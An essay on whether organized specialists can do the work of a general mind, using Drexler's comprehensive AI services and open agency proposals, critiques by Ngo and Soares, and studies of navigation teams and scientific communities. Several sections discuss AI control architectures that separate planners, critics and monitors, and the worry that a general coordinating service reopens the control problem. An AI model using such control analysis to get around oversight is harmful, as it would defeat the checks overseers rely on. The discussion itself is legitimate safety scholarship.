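# Scientific communities as evidence that organized specialists can do the work of a general mind

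## What does the success of science prove about building general capability from specialists?

In scientific research, the people who build an instrument, the people who run it, the statisticians who analyse its output and the theorists who interpret it often come from different trades. Each has years of separate training, and none of them could do the whole job or check every part of it, yet together they produce coherent results. Philosophers, historians and sociologists have long studied how that happens, and the question has recently also come up in debates about artificial intelligence. Some researchers hold that very capable AI need not be one mind that can do everything, because many limited systems, suitably organized, could do the same work, much as a community of specialists does. Critics answer that the comparison proves far less than it seems to, because every specialist in a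 laboratory is a human being who could have learned a different trade.

Four terms recur in this dispute. Integration means combining separately produced pieces of work or knowledge into one coherent result. In a house, for example, the electrician's cables and the plumber's pipes have to run through the same walls without colliding, and someone or something has to ensure this. An interface is an agreed form in which one part passes its work to another. With a wall socket, for example, a lamp maker does not need to know anything about power stations, as long as both sides use the same plug and voltage.

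General intelligence is the capacity to learn and reason about almost any subject, including unfamiliar ones. A nurse who retrains as a bookkeeper and learns to drive and cook is using it. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that people often disagree about the exact definition of artificial general intelligence, but the everyday sense is enough to follow the argument about science.

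A bounded AI service is an AI system that performs a defined task with limited resources and time. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a book-length report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the engineer Eric Drexler uses translation as the model example. The service takes text in one language, produces text in another, and then stops. Limiting the task doesn't require limiting the system's knowledge. A translation service might do better if it knew a good deal of psychology, history and chemistry, and it would still only translate.

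### The argument in steps

Laid out in order, the case for building general capability out of specialists goes like this:

1. Science achieves what no member of it could achieve alone.
2. No single mind does the integrating, since nobody holds all the knowledge that goes into a large result.
3. So the organization does it, through its division of labour, its interfaces and its procedures for checking.
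4. So an organization of bounded AI services could do it too, and the whole would have general capability although no part of it did.

Drexler gives the most developed version of this kind of argument, though his examples are mostly companies and engineering projects, with few laboratories.

Drexler starts from the claim that organizations already have superhuman competence. A chemical company can finance, design, build and run a plant, which no chemist could do alone. Adam Smith saw this advantage even in pin-making. Drexler then gives two reasons why capable organizations divide their knowledge, and these differ considerably in how well they apply when the workers are machines.

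One reason people specialize is that they learn slowly and there is a great deal to know, so they have to divide the learning among themselves. Four people can study organic chemistry, financial management, mechanical engineering and customer relations at the same time, because little in any of these subjects depends on the others. A machine that learned fast enough would not need to divide the learning this way.

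The other reason concerns doing the work. Drexler argues that even a worker free of human limits on attention and communication would gain little by merging the daily tasks of the chemist, the accountant, the engineer and the sales manager. Much information flows within each job and little between them, a property the economist Herbert Simon called near-decomposability. Someone who built a single opaque system to do all four jobs would only reproduce the same divisions inside it, where nobody could see them.

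Drexler concludes from this clustering that the knowledge needed to manage across tasks has only limited overlap with the knowledge central to the tasks themselves. In developing and operating a chemical-processing system, for example, the manager does not need to be a better chemist than the chemists.

Anyone who has worked in a firm will find it plausible that a manager's knowledge overlaps only a little with the specialists' knowledge. But the manager's knowledge may still be extensive and broad, and a system built for one kind of task might not be able to have it. A person who runs a chemical plant has to understand contracts, safety law, the moods of a workforce and what an engineer means by "probably fine".

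Drexler also cites evidence from machine learning. In a translation system that Shazeer and colleagues described in 2017, a managing component sent each fragment of a sentence to a few small networks chosen from a pool of thousands. The small networks all began with the same design but specialized during training in particular features of grammar and meaning. This allowed a thousandfold increase in the system's capacity. A division of labour thus emerged even in a task that looks indivisible, which supports the case for specialization. But the managing component and the small networks were trained together as one system, and nobody specified beforehand what each network was for. The system is therefore no evidence about services that different people build separately, to a written description, and then try to combine.

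### Covering the space of tasks

Even if many bounded services exist, something still has to get each task to a service that can do it. Drexler proposes thinking of all possible tasks as points in a space, with similar tasks close together, and of services as tiles that cover parts of that space. Broader services are larger tiles. A gap between tiles represents tasks for which nobody has yet built a service.

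He means this as a picture, but also as something engineers could build. Neural networks already represent images, sentences and products as embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that one can treat as directions in a space of tens to thousands of dimensions. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the inner product of two such vectors after scaling each to length one:

cos(q, k) = (q · k) / (|q| |k|)

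The similarity is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and close to 0 for almost any two random directions in a space of many dimensions, so a value well above 0 is unlikely to be chance. In Drexler's scheme, q stands for the task and k for a service, and the system picks the services most similar to the task. The numbers for a task would encode the kind of job (vision, planning, language), its subject, the form of the answer and practical limits such as the time allowed. Given a request to label the objects in a photograph of Mars, the system might find no service trained on Mars but pick one trained on deserts, which engineers could then adapt.

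The search itself takes little computation. By the time of the report, a single processor could find a hundred near neighbours among more than ten million vectors in milliseconds, and the Chinese retailer Alibaba used the method to recommend products across billions of items and customers.

To handle tasks that no existing service covers, Drexler suggests a second layer of services that make new services. This layer covers a wide range of tasks but is slow and expensive on first use. Beneath it he pictures a layer of AI systems that do research and development, which is broader and more expensive still. He concludes that a collection that can extend itself in this way already is general artificial intelligence, because it has the capacity to learn and apply an indefinitely broad range of knowledge and skills, which is what "general intelligence" requires. It differs from the usual picture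 mainly in not being one agent.

The retail example tests scale well but says little about integration, because a shopper who types "garden hose" already knows what they need. In most hard work, someone has to divide the problem into tasks before they can be matched to services, and then decide whether the answers fit together. Drexler expects services to do this too, with some specializing in coordinating the others. That may be right, but the argument then depends entirely on what a coordinating service would have to know, which the picture of tiles doesn't explain. The deepest layer raises the same difficulty, because a system that can do research in any domain where a gap appears looks a lot like the general mind that the tiles were supposed to replace.

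### Roles that any system could fill

In *The Open Agency Model* (2023), written after large language models had arrived, Drexler shifted the emphasis from the parts of a system to the roles they play. He described an "open agency" for large undertakings such as building a factory or developing a drug. Generative models produce many competing plans on request. Other models, built independently, criticize and compare the plans, most of which are discarded. People use these assessments to choose among them. Separate systems then carry out the chosen steps, each with a schedule and a budget, while monitors report on results so that the plan can change. He thought a single agent was adequate for tasks that require fast decisions, such as driving a car or playing a board game.

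He warned that "division of labor does not imply division of competence". The architecture describes roles and how they relate, and one large, arbitrarily capable model could in principle fill any or all of the roles.

This changes the purpose of the comparison with human organizations. A reader could take the 2019 report to mean that general capability can be assembled from parts that lack it. An open agency is instead meant to keep capable systems under control by separating the roles of planner, critic and actor, as a company separates the people who spend money from the people who audit the accounts. It could work very well for that purpose without strengthening or weakening step 4 of the argument, because the success of a committee of generalists isn't evidence of what a committee of narrow tools could do.

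Drexler's latest restatement, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, returns to institutions. Planning teams generate alternatives, decision-makers choose, operational units carry out bounded tasks, and monitoring leads to revised plans. He observes that no single person understands everything and no unified agent is in control, yet spacecraft that people built reach the Moon. Authority, delegation, accountability and review keep the work on course, without anyone having to control what the participants privately think or want. AI systems could take over these roles, and he thinks they would be steadier in them than people with careers and ambitions of their own. This condenses steps 1 to 4 into a paragraph. However, the essay treats the Moon example as needing no analysis, and does not discuss who made the pieces of the spacecraft fit together or what those people had to understand to do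 it.

Drexler's June 2025 essay *Orchestrating Intelligence* comes closer to answering this question. He argues that in a world of specialized AI "generality itself becomes a specialty". In his view, large general models become orchestrators, which split up a task, hand out the parts and combine the results. He compares them to a prime contractor on an aircraft programme. An orchestrator would need to know what to ask, but could leave most of the answers to others.

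Drexler argues partly from the cost of training. That cost grows roughly with a model's number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) times the quantity of training text. Since the best quantity of text also grows with the number of parameters, cost rises roughly as the square of model size. The budget for one model of 500 billion parameters would therefore pay for 100 models of 50 billion, or 10,000 models of 5 billion, which together would hold ten or a hundred times as much information as the large one. Drexler acknowledges that this counts only computing costs. He attributes the limited results up to then to the costs of creating and coordinating specialists, and the cost of coordination is the point in dispute.

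The available components had changed between the 2019 report and these later essays. Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, objected that the report had neglected foundation models, which are large models trained on very broad data and then adapted to particular tasks. The report had given him the impression, perhaps unintended, of an economy in which engineers train a separate model from scratch for every task. One reader who commented on Barnett's piece went further and saw a trend towards one huge system that acts as a unit. Drexler concedes that he had no idea how strong and general language models would become, but maintains that the broader picture still holds.

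It survives in a way, but its relation to science has changed. A foundation model that a hospital has tuned for cardiology resembles a human cardiologist, since both could do other things. The closer the resemblance, the more we can infer about such a system from the success of human specialists, and the less we can infer about tools that can only do one thing.

### What the critics say

Richard Ngo wrote *Comments on CAIS* (2019) after several conversations with Drexler, whose term CAIS, or "comprehensive AI services", refers to the full collection of AI services. Ngo agreed with much of Drexler's view and thought AI services would probably replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone built a single system better than humans at nearly everything. His central objection is that making the services more powerful makes it harder to ensure that each is safe by itself,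 while making them less powerful makes it harder to combine them into something that can compete with a unified agent.

Ngo's argument about combining specialists rests on several points. He says many complex tasks are hard to divide, and gives the essay he was writing as an example. For almost all of it, he had to keep in mind a general impression of Drexler's ideas, which he had formed through reading and conversation, revised as he wrote, and based on a wide range of background knowledge. It is hard to see how that work could be divided between an understanding service and an essay-writing service. Ngo also doubts that modules whose roles people specify, or can even understand, will stay competitive with structures that a system learns for itself, though he doesn't object to modules as such. If any useful piece of computation counted as a service, each lobe of the brain would be one too,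 and the idea would lose its content.

He adds that people use much the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If many services need the same faculties, it would be more efficient to build them once, in one system, which could also pick up new tasks quickly without retraining.

Ngo also thinks that getting even a full set of effective, bounded modules to perform well together on new tasks would be difficult and would need "a broad understanding of the world". He calls the system that does this an overseer. It would have to plan, follow complicated projects over long periods and allocate the other services, so it is much harder to see how to keep it bounded. He guesses that Drexler would reply that the overseer could also be built from bounded services. The disagreement would then be about how well an overseer built that way could compete.

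Ngo's claim doesn't contradict Drexler's chemical plant example, because the two are about different situations. Drexler's manager can rely on an existing division of labour, since chemistry and accounting are established professions. Ngo is talking about tasks that nobody has yet worked out how to divide. A manager might need little of the specialists' knowledge in the first situation and a lot in the second. How much scientific work resembles each is an empirical question.

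Organizations of human specialists have never had to compete with a human generalist who knew everything the specialists knew, because no such person can exist. The fact that they outperform individual scientists is therefore weak evidence about how organized specialists would compare with a single machine that could learn all the subjects. Drexler would have to rely on his claim that merging unrelated jobs brings little benefit even without human limits. That may be true of chemistry and customer relations, but it is less obviously true of the chemistry and medicine involved in developing a drug.

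How much these objections weaken the services model depends on what the model is meant to be. In *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, Owen Cotton-Barratt reads Drexler's recent writing as an attempt to make readers aware of what people could build, not quite a prediction or a prescription. If the model describes a possibility, it could still be right even if something else proved more efficient, but not if the parts couldn't be combined at all.

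Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, makes a shorter and harsher objection in a 2022 survey of proposals for AI safety. He argues that splitting the system into separate services either loses "the heart of intelligence", leaving the services too weak to matter, or leaves one of them with enough general intelligence to bring back the whole problem of controlling it. He says that he is answering an "imaginary" Eric, that he has probably got the real Eric's views wrong in important ways, and that he is summarizing his own outlook without arguing for it in full.

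Soares asserts this but gives no independent reason in his reply to think that intelligence has a heart, something that a system either has whole or lacks altogether. Drexler can also accept part of the objection, since an open agency allows highly capable models in every role. He would deny that capability in a role brings the control problem with it when the task is bounded and independent critics examine the output. Still, the objection suggests something to look for. If Soares is right, anyone who inspects a successful organization closely should find a place where it depends on general understanding, and should see it fail when that understanding is missing.

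### Narrow by training and narrow by capacity

Human organizations are an awkward test of whether specialists can produce general capability, because the people in them all have general understanding. A biochemist who knows nothing about accounting is narrow by training and could learn it, whereas a chess program is narrow by capacity and cannot work outside its one kind of task. Drexler notes in *Why intelligence isn't a thing* that we call children intelligent for what they can learn and adults for what they can do. Scientific specialists are narrow in what they can do but remain general in what they can learn.

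Steps 1 to 3 of the argument concern people who are narrow by training. Step 4 replaces them with systems that may be narrow by capacity, and nothing in the earlier steps justifies the replacement. The argument also has an earlier gap, because the fact that no single mind does all of the integrating doesn't show that no mind does any of it. A thousand people might each do a little where their work meets someone else's. For example, a technician notices that a column of temperatures makes no sense and realizes that the other laboratory records them in Fahrenheit. A statistician reads enough genetics over a weekend to ask the right question on Monday. Neither event appears on an organization chart, and both require abilities far outside the person's job description.

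This is an objection to the inference, and the conclusion may still be true. People have general intelligence at work whether or not the work uses it. A pocket calculator can replace a clerk who adds up columns of figures, so a device with no generality can do at least some of what generally intelligent members contribute. But every ordinary scientific community has both an organization and general minds inside it, so we can't tell from the success of science alone how much each contributes. We could separate their contributions by comparing work that fits together because of a fixed standard, work that fits together only because people keep talking to each other, groups whose members are less able or see very little of the whole, and, more recently, groups whose members are not people.

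Three readings of the success of science are open, and they lead one to expect different things from such cases.

Organization may be enough to integrate scientists' work. If so, the division of labour, the interfaces and the checks make the pieces fit together, and scientists' wider abilities mostly don't contribute to this. Work should then keep fitting together when people follow a standard without understanding their neighbours' fields, and failures should usually come from a badly drawn division or a badly designed interface. Replacing the scientists one by one with bounded services would lose little.

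Alternatively, the members may use their own general intelligence to integrate the work, while the organization mainly puts them in touch with one another. Close observation should then find people improvising repairs almost everywhere, and written procedures should work only because people know when to depart from them. Groups should also get worse quickly as their members become less able, even when the rules stay the same. If science works this way, its success is evidence that many general minds can do more than one, which nobody doubted, and it doesn't support step 4.

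The remaining possibility is that a project needs general capability only at certain points. These probably include first dividing the problem into parts, designing the interfaces between them, handling cases that no procedure covers, and judging whether the assembled result makes sense. Specialists could do the rest. Drexler's prime contractor, Ngo's overseer and the compartment where Soares expects to find a general system could each fill this general role. The important questions would then be how many such points a project has, whether anyone can know in advance where they will fall, and how much a person or machine at one of them has to understand about everything else.

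## How can a team work out something that no member works out?

When a large ship enters harbour, up to ten people may share the job of working out its position, and some of them handle only a few digits at a time. Such a team is small enough for one observer to watch almost everything that passes between its members, which nobody can do with a scientific field. Edwin Hutchins, later a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego, began observing these teams in earnest in 1984, as a civilian psychologist in a Navy laboratory. The work became his book *Cognition in the Wild* (1995).

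Hutchins's approach is called distributed cognition, the view that thinking can be spread over several people and their instruments. Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh (2000) argue in *Distributed Cognition* that a process is cognitive because of how its parts work together, wherever those parts are. An analyst can therefore ask the same questions about a ship's bridge that a psychologist asks about a person: what information comes in, what form it takes and what happens to it next. The bridge is in some ways easier to study, because its crew speak, write or draw much of the information where an observer can hear or see it.

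### From a landmark to a pencil line

One person can usually navigate a ship alone. Seifert and Hutchins explain in *Learning from Error* that a team takes over in harbours and other confined waters, where the work may be too much for one person. Charles Bazerman describes the team's routine, which is usually repeated every three minutes, in Keller and Bazerman's *Review Symposium* (1996).

Before each round, someone chooses three landmarks that will lie in suitably different directions from the ship's next position. At a signal over the intercom, two sailors, one on each side of the ship, find the landmarks through telescopic sights. Each sight shows the landmark and a scale linked to the gyrocompass, which finds true north with a spinning wheel instead of a magnet. A sailor can then read the direction of a tower on the shore as a number, such as 120 degrees clockwise from north.

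The sailor speaks the number into the intercom. A recorder on the bridge writes it in a log and repeats it aloud for the plotter. The plotter turns the number back into an angle by setting it on a hoey, a protractor with a long arm, then lays the hoey on the chart so that the arm passes through the printed landmark, and draws a pencil line. The ship must be somewhere on that line.

Two lines are enough to fix a position, so the third is a check. If every bearing were perfect, the three lines would meet at a point, but in practice they form a small triangle. A one-degree error in the bearing of a landmark two nautical miles away moves the line about 65 metres sideways at the ship. A large triangle therefore means something has gone wrong between sighting the landmarks and drawing the lines on the chart, though it doesn't show where. In a later essay, *Imagining the Cognitive Life of Things*,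 Hutchins says a navigator's anxiety is generally proportional to the size of the triangle.

Meanwhile, other sailors measure the water's depth and take readings from radar and other devices to compare with the visual fix. The navigator and an assistant supervise.

Each change of form makes the next person's task simpler. The sailor at the sight has to recognize a tower and read a scale without considering where the ship is, and the plotter does not need to see the tower. Hutchins thinks such tools replace a difficult task with an easier one, and that people are wrong to say the tools amplify the mind.

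He illustrates this with the three-minute rule, which also appears in AcaWiki's summary of Hutchins's 1990 chapter *The technology of team navigation*. A navigator who knows how many yards the ship has covered in three minutes divides by 100 to get its speed in knots, or nautical miles per hour. A nautical mile is roughly 2,000 yards and three minutes is a twentieth of an hour, so a ship making 15 knots covers about 15 × 2,000 / 20 = 1,500 yards. The navigator only has to drop two zeros, because someone else noticed long ago that the units work out this way.

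### How a cockpit "remembers"

Hutchins applied the same analysis to airline pilots preparing to land. A wing shaped for fast flight cannot hold an aircraft up at low speed, so the crew extend slats and flaps, movable surfaces that enlarge the wing, as the aircraft slows. Each setting has a minimum safe speed that depends on the aircraft's weight, and getting it wrong can be fatal. In *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* (1995), Hutchins follows these speeds through the cockpit of a McDonnell Douglas MD-80, drawing on more than 100 flights as an observer in various airliners.

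About half an hour before landing, while the crew still have time to spare, the pilot who isn't flying reads the aircraft's weight from a display. If it is 121,600 pounds, that pilot opens a booklet to the card for 122,000. The card lists minimum speeds of 227 knots with the slats and flaps retracted, 177 with the slats out and 152 with the flaps at 15 degrees, and a landing speed of 128 knots with the flaps fully extended. The crew don't have to calculate these speeds because they are already printed on the card for that weight.

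The pilot puts the card where both can see it and reads the speeds aloud. Both pilots then slide small markers, called speed bugs, to those speeds on the rims of their airspeed dials. Later, the pilot who is flying watches the needle approach a marker and calls for the next flap setting. The other pilot moves the lever and can check the speed while doing so.

With the markers in place, the pilots compare two positions on a dial and no longer have to recall a number. Hutchins objects to calling the markers a memory aid, because they do nothing for the pilots' memories. He concludes that the whole arrangement of cards, dials, speech and pilots does the remembering. One can accept this description without deciding whether a group literally knows anything, a question that also arises for research collaborations.

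The pilots still contribute a good deal. They have to know which flap setting each marker stands for, since the dial doesn't permanently show this, and they may notice that a speed looks odd for an aircraft of that weight. They also use the equipment in ways its designers never planned. On the final approach, an orange marker shows the target speed, and the pilot who isn't flying must call out any deviation of more than five knots. Because the base of the marker covers about ten knots of the dial, that pilot can just check whether the needle points at any part of it, instead of subtracting one speed from the other.

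The engineer who wrote the specification for the equivalent Boeing instrument told Hutchins that the document didn't state how wide the base should be. The engineers had drawn the base wide enough to find easily and narrow enough not to hide more than one large mark on the scale. Hollan and colleagues describe how manufacturers later replaced the dials with digital strips, removing features that pilots had been using. In the 737-700, Boeing went back to a digital copy of the old dial. This suggests that organizing work around a well-designed interface isn't enough to integrate it, because part of what made this interface work was something the users had discovered for themselves, and the designers who removed it didn't know it was there.

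### When the gyrocompass failed

Hutchins also recorded a navigation team whose routine had collapsed. Their ship was entering a narrow channel when its main gyrocompass failed. The crew could still measure relative bearings, which are angles between the ship's bow and a landmark, but these don't give directions on a chart unless one also knows where the bow is pointing. For that they had to use a magnetic compass and correct it twice. Magnetic north differs from true north by an amount that depends on where the ship is, called variation. The ship's own iron also pulls the needle, by an amount that depends on its heading, and navigators call this error deviation. The true bearing is then

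TB = C + D + V + RB

where C is the compass heading, D the deviation, V the variation and RB the relative bearing. Suppose the compass reads 300 degrees, the deviation is 3, the variation is 14 and a tower stands 60 degrees to the right of the bow. The sum is 377, and taking away a full circle of 360 gives a true bearing of 17 degrees.

That makes three additions for each line and nine for each fix, where before there were none, all while the ship was moving. As long as the ship holds its heading, C + D + V is the same for all three landmarks, so a team can work it out once and then add each relative bearing. This takes five additions instead of nine, and two people can conveniently divide the job after the shared sum.

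Hutchins (1991), in *Organizing Work by Adaptation*, reports that the team searched rather chaotically through different ways of doing the sums and sharing them out, then settled into a stable arrangement that, in hindsight, looked like the work of a good designer. The members had thought consciously about some parts of it, but the division of the mental work arose as individuals adjusted to what their own task seemed to demand at the time. Hutchins concludes that the organization discovered the solution before any of its members did, although they may have understood and learned it afterwards.

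"Discovered" is a strong word for this. The case does show that people can arrive at a sensible division of labour without any of them planning the whole, which counts in favour of organization. However, it is one team on one occasion, and the people adjusting to one another could all do arithmetic in more than one order and take over parts of one another's work. Parts that could each perform only one fixed operation would have had much less to adjust.

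The team's sums were also wrong. By Hutchins's count, the crew plotted 38 lines of position, or about a dozen fixes, with various versions of the formula that all left out deviation. Dividing the additions differently could not have corrected this error. Somebody had to realize that a term was missing, and the plotted positions gradually became accurate again only after the team included it.

### Knowing the next person's job

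Even on ordinary days the navigation teams made a surprising number of mistakes. Seifert and Hutchins observed teams on several ships and found that the members caught and corrected virtually all of these errors before passing on their results, so the final positions gave little sign of how many there had been.

Seifert and Hutchins argue that people detect an error when they can see or hear it, know enough to recognize it, are paying attention, and look at the work from an angle that makes it stand out. Members of navigation teams gain the necessary knowledge over their careers. A novice starts by taking bearings and moves on to recording and plotting, which is also the order in which information passes through the team. Whoever receives a bad number has therefore usually done the job that produced it. Seifert and Hutchins note that nobody seems to have intended this.

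One of their examples shows what such knowledge makes possible. At noon, with the ship due west of the harbour entrance, someone asked a novice how much further west it could go and still be back by four o'clock. The novice measured how far the ship travelled in an hour and marked off four such lengths from the harbour, which was much too far. A more experienced sailor pointed out that they couldn't keep going west until they reached that mark. The correct method is to take the four hours available, subtract the time it would take to get home from the present position, and spend half of the remainder going west. If the harbour is an hour away, three hours remain, so the ship can go west for an hour and a half and then needs two and a half hours to return.

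To explain the mistake, the experienced sailor had to work out which problem the novice had actually solved. Seifert and Hutchins call this modelling the other person's reasoning. Formal descriptions of position fixing don't include it, and a team whose members could each do only their own step couldn't do it.

Training people in overlapping knowledge takes time, and working within earshot of everyone else is distracting. People also don't always use what they know. Sailors taking bearings often behaved as "meter readers", passing on digits without considering whether the direction was plausible, and so missed errors they were able to recognize. Seifert and Hutchins suggest putting a full compass circle in front of them as a reminder, but warn that an observer who expects a certain reading may start to see it. Some ships add an evaluator, a qualified navigator whose only job is to watch for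 mistakes.

Navy ships also have a more independent check. In *The Technology of Team Navigation*, a thread on the mariners' forum gCaptain, a contributor says that Hutchins's description matches what happened on Navy bridges between 1972 and 1987. They add that another team plotted the ship's position by radar at the same time, ready to take over if visibility dropped.

Mariners turn to other people and older skills in an emergency. In *Batten the Hatches* (2026), a study of how military mariners respond to cybersecurity incidents, 10 of the 16 participants would bring in extra people, such as engineers or more navigators. Five were openly uncomfortable about operating without satellite positioning. Several thought that reliance on electronics had weakened the traditional skills their back-ups often depended on.

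The overlap in navigators' skills also limits what they can tell us about science. A senior navigator may have done every job in the team and can do the whole calculation alone on a quiet day at sea. The team exists because the work has to be fast. In a large scientific project, the statistician has usually never learned the biochemist's job, and nobody could do all the work even with unlimited time.

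### Who made the chart?

During an ordinary fix, the chart supplies the positions of the landmarks, which a surveyor measured years earlier. The procedures determine who speaks when and ensure there is always a third line. The people recognize towers, read scales, draw lines and notice when something looks wrong. Much of the integration is therefore done before anyone comes on watch. Hollan and colleagues describe culture as a process that accumulates partial solutions to common problems, so nobody has to start from nothing.

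Hutchins's comparison with traditional navigation in Micronesia shows how much difference these inherited solutions make. Micronesian navigators cross open ocean without charts, judging their progress by how islands shift against the rising and setting points of stars. When no island is in view, they imagine one. Bazerman takes this as evidence that navigation is possible without the abstractions of a Western chart. A team with a chart and protractor can do with pencil lines what a Micronesian navigator does largely in the imagination.

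The sociologist Bruno Latour, who admired the book, raises the objection in the same symposium that what holds for sailors following a routine may not hold for the scientists, such as Galileo and Mercator, whose work went into their charts and instruments. If so, individuals still did the high-level thinking, only earlier. Latour replies that historians of science have found much the same pattern among scientists, with discoveries belonging to whole communities and their instruments. He also points out that engineers and cartographers have already prepared the harbour for the sailors by placing landmarks where the map requires them.

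Mercator may well have depended on instruments and on other people's measurements, as Latour replies, but that doesn't show that he or they could have done the work without broad understanding. The navigation studies are about a team using a division of labour that other people had perfected over centuries, so they are weak evidence about how anyone creates one.

### The people in the account

Latour described the person in Hutchins's theory as "very lightly equipped", like an executive whose desk is empty because someone or something else is doing all the work. He saw this as a strength. In *Re: empty desks*, a message to a scholarly mailing list, pprior (1996) objected that the theory still needs some notion of the person. Another subscriber read Latour more generously, arguing that an empty desk is still a desk, so the image keeps some notion of the person.

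Hutchins later accepted much of the criticism. He wrote that *Cognition in the Wild* described tools and social processes at length but said almost nothing about navigators as flesh-and-blood people. In *Embodied Practices of Ship Navigation*, he proposes that teams cope with disruption partly because of how navigators use their bodies. To test this, he went back to the gyrocompass failure using digitized copies of his old videos. He admits that his 1995 analysis failed to explain how the plotter found the missing term, and he now had an explanation.

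The plotter had drawn three lines and got a triangle that was much too large. He laid the hoey near the first line and nudged it slightly clockwise, which would have made the triangle smaller. A few seconds later he did the same with the second line. He then said the third bearing aloud, 120 degrees, and began moving the arm towards that number on the scale. Turning the arm clockwise moves it towards higher numbers, so the movement that would shrink the triangle would also make the bearing slightly larger, and all three bearings needed that correction.

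This pattern is informative because a misread bearing would have displaced only one line. If the same term is missing from all three sums, each line is rotated by the same angle around its landmark, and rotating all three back by that angle closes the triangle. Hutchins argues that the plotter was reasoning with the hoey, and that anyone analyzing only the sums would have dismissed its small movements as irrelevant to the task.

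Hutchins's response restores the body's role in the account, but it doesn't settle how much understanding a person needs. He follows the psychologist David Rumelhart and colleagues, who suggested in 1986 that people are naturally good at only a few things, such as matching patterns, handling objects and imagining simple movements, and achieve much of the rest by using these abilities on cultural tools. The plotter's nudges fit that description well. But Hutchins acknowledges that the step from "all three need a little more" to "we have left out deviation" was not visible. He thinks ordinary association could explain it, because a small amount to add to every bearing is so close to what navigators understand by deviation. That is plausible for a man who had already learned what deviation was, but someone trained only to line up the protractor could have made the same movements without finding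 out what was wrong.

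## How does a scientific community spread its effort with nobody in charge?

Unlike a ship's navigation team, which shares an intercom and has a navigator who can give orders, most scientists working on the same problem never meet, and nobody can tell them all what to do. They still have to avoid all trying the same approach, and their results have to fit together.

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi thought science worked well because nobody directed it. In *The Republic of Science* (1962), he imagines many helpers trying to finish a huge jigsaw puzzle as quickly as possible. If each helper takes away an equal share of the pieces, few of those pieces will fit together. Giving each helper a duplicate of the full set is only slightly better. The helpers do best when they work on one puzzle in sight of each other, so that whenever someone fits a piece, the others can look for the next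 step it makes possible.

Polanyi calls this coordination by mutual adjustment. To test whether a group is coordinated, he suggests isolating its members. People shelling peas would shell just as many in separate rooms, but isolated scientists would work through the problems they already knew about and then run out of problems worth solving.

Scientists follow each other's progress through publications, as the helpers do by watching the puzzle. Polanyi compares publications to prices, which let buyers and sellers adjust to one another without anyone planning the economy. He was arguing against British campaigners who, from the late 1930s, wanted to steer research towards public welfare. He claimed that a central authority would make the whole group only as effective as the one person directing it. The puzzle example doesn't establish this, because a supervisor could send three helpers to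 the sky and two to the castle without choosing their pieces, and would probably save time.

Judging a scientific result takes training, unlike seeing whether a jigsaw piece fits. Polanyi accepts that no scientist soundly understands more than a tiny fraction of science, but he relies on the overlap between their areas of knowledge. Scientists can usually judge some fields next to their own, and their neighbours can judge the fields beyond, so chains of people who partly understand each other connect astronomy to medicine. Scientific opinion is then spread over thousands of people, each of whom accepts most of it at second hand, which philosophers call epistemic dependence. Like the navigation teams, whose members had often done the job before theirs, Polanyi's community depends on people who understand more than their own task.

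Spreading effort this way also depends on researchers seeing each other's results. In 1935 Grete Hermann found a flaw in John von Neumann's proof, which supposedly ruled out a deterministic theory underneath quantum mechanics. Her criticism had no impact. John Bell found the same flaw in 1964, and physicists gave him the credit. Rubin and Schneider use the case in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery* to show that credit goes to whoever people happen to hear about. The case also shows that a published result can go unused for 29 years.

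### Six scientists and two methods

Scientists who adjust to one another's work could still all choose the same approach. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines a group of chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray photographs, or they can guess and build models. Everyone agrees that X-rays give any individual the better chance of success, so each chemist reasonably uses them. The group never finds the structure, because only model-building would have worked.

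Kitcher concludes that a community can need some members to pursue an idea that looks inferior. When Alfred Wegener proposed that continents drift, geophysicists seemed to have shown that moving them would take impossibly large forces. A few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory through the 1920s and 1930s. Kitcher thinks it was better for geology that they did, even if they were being unreasonable.

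To work out how many people should do this, Kitcher gives each method a return function, which is its chance of success when n people use it. Take an invented case with six scientists and two methods:

p₁(n) = 0.8(1 − 0.5ⁿ)

p₂(n) = 0.5(1 − 0.5ⁿ)

The first method's chance of success can't exceed 0.8, and the second's can't exceed 0.5, however many people join. Each new person closes half of the remaining gap to that limit, so the fifth helps much less than the first. Suppose also that the two methods succeed or fail independently. (Kitcher instead assumes, to simplify his algebra, that they can't both succeed.) With four people on the first method and two on the second, the chances are 0.75 and 0.375, so the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.25 × 0.625, or about 0.84.

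Now suppose that the scientists care only about prizes. Whenever a method succeeds, the people using it share a prize equally.

| People on method 1 | People on method 2 | Chance that at least one method works | Expected share on method 1 | Expected share on method 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0.79 | 0.13 | – |
| 5 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.84 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 0.15 |

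If all six start on the better method, one of them can nearly double their expected share by switching to the other. A second person then gains by switching too. A third would lose by switching, and either of the two who switched would lose by going back, so the group settles with four on the better method and two on the other. This split also gives the group its best chance of solving the problem, though nobody had to care about that chance or calculate it.

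The match between selfishness and the common good is partly luck. Suppose instead that there is only one prize, and that if both methods work, each is equally likely to succeed first. With four people on the first method and two on the second, each of the two expects about 0.12 of the prize but could get 0.14 by switching back. The group therefore settles at five and one, with a 0.83 chance of success, which is better than 0.79 but not the best available.

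Kitcher found a more serious problem with methods that need a critical mass of people to make progress. A scientist who switches to such a method alone gains nothing, so a large community of selfish scientists can get stuck on the other method, as the high-minded chemists did. His remedy is a laboratory head who can switch a whole team at once. A scientific community without a central authority may therefore still work better if some of its members have authority over small groups.

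The scientists also have to know roughly how promising each method is and how many people are using it, an assumption Kitcher defends as an idealization. Muldoon and Weisberg later simulated scientists with limited information about both, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* (2023) reports that these simulated scientists no longer divided their labour optimally.

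### Why reward only whoever is first?

Scientists have a reward system that resembles Kitcher's prize. Under the priority rule, the first person to make a discovery gets the credit, and someone a week behind may get none. Credit doesn't depend on effort or talent, which looks unfair and possibly wasteful.

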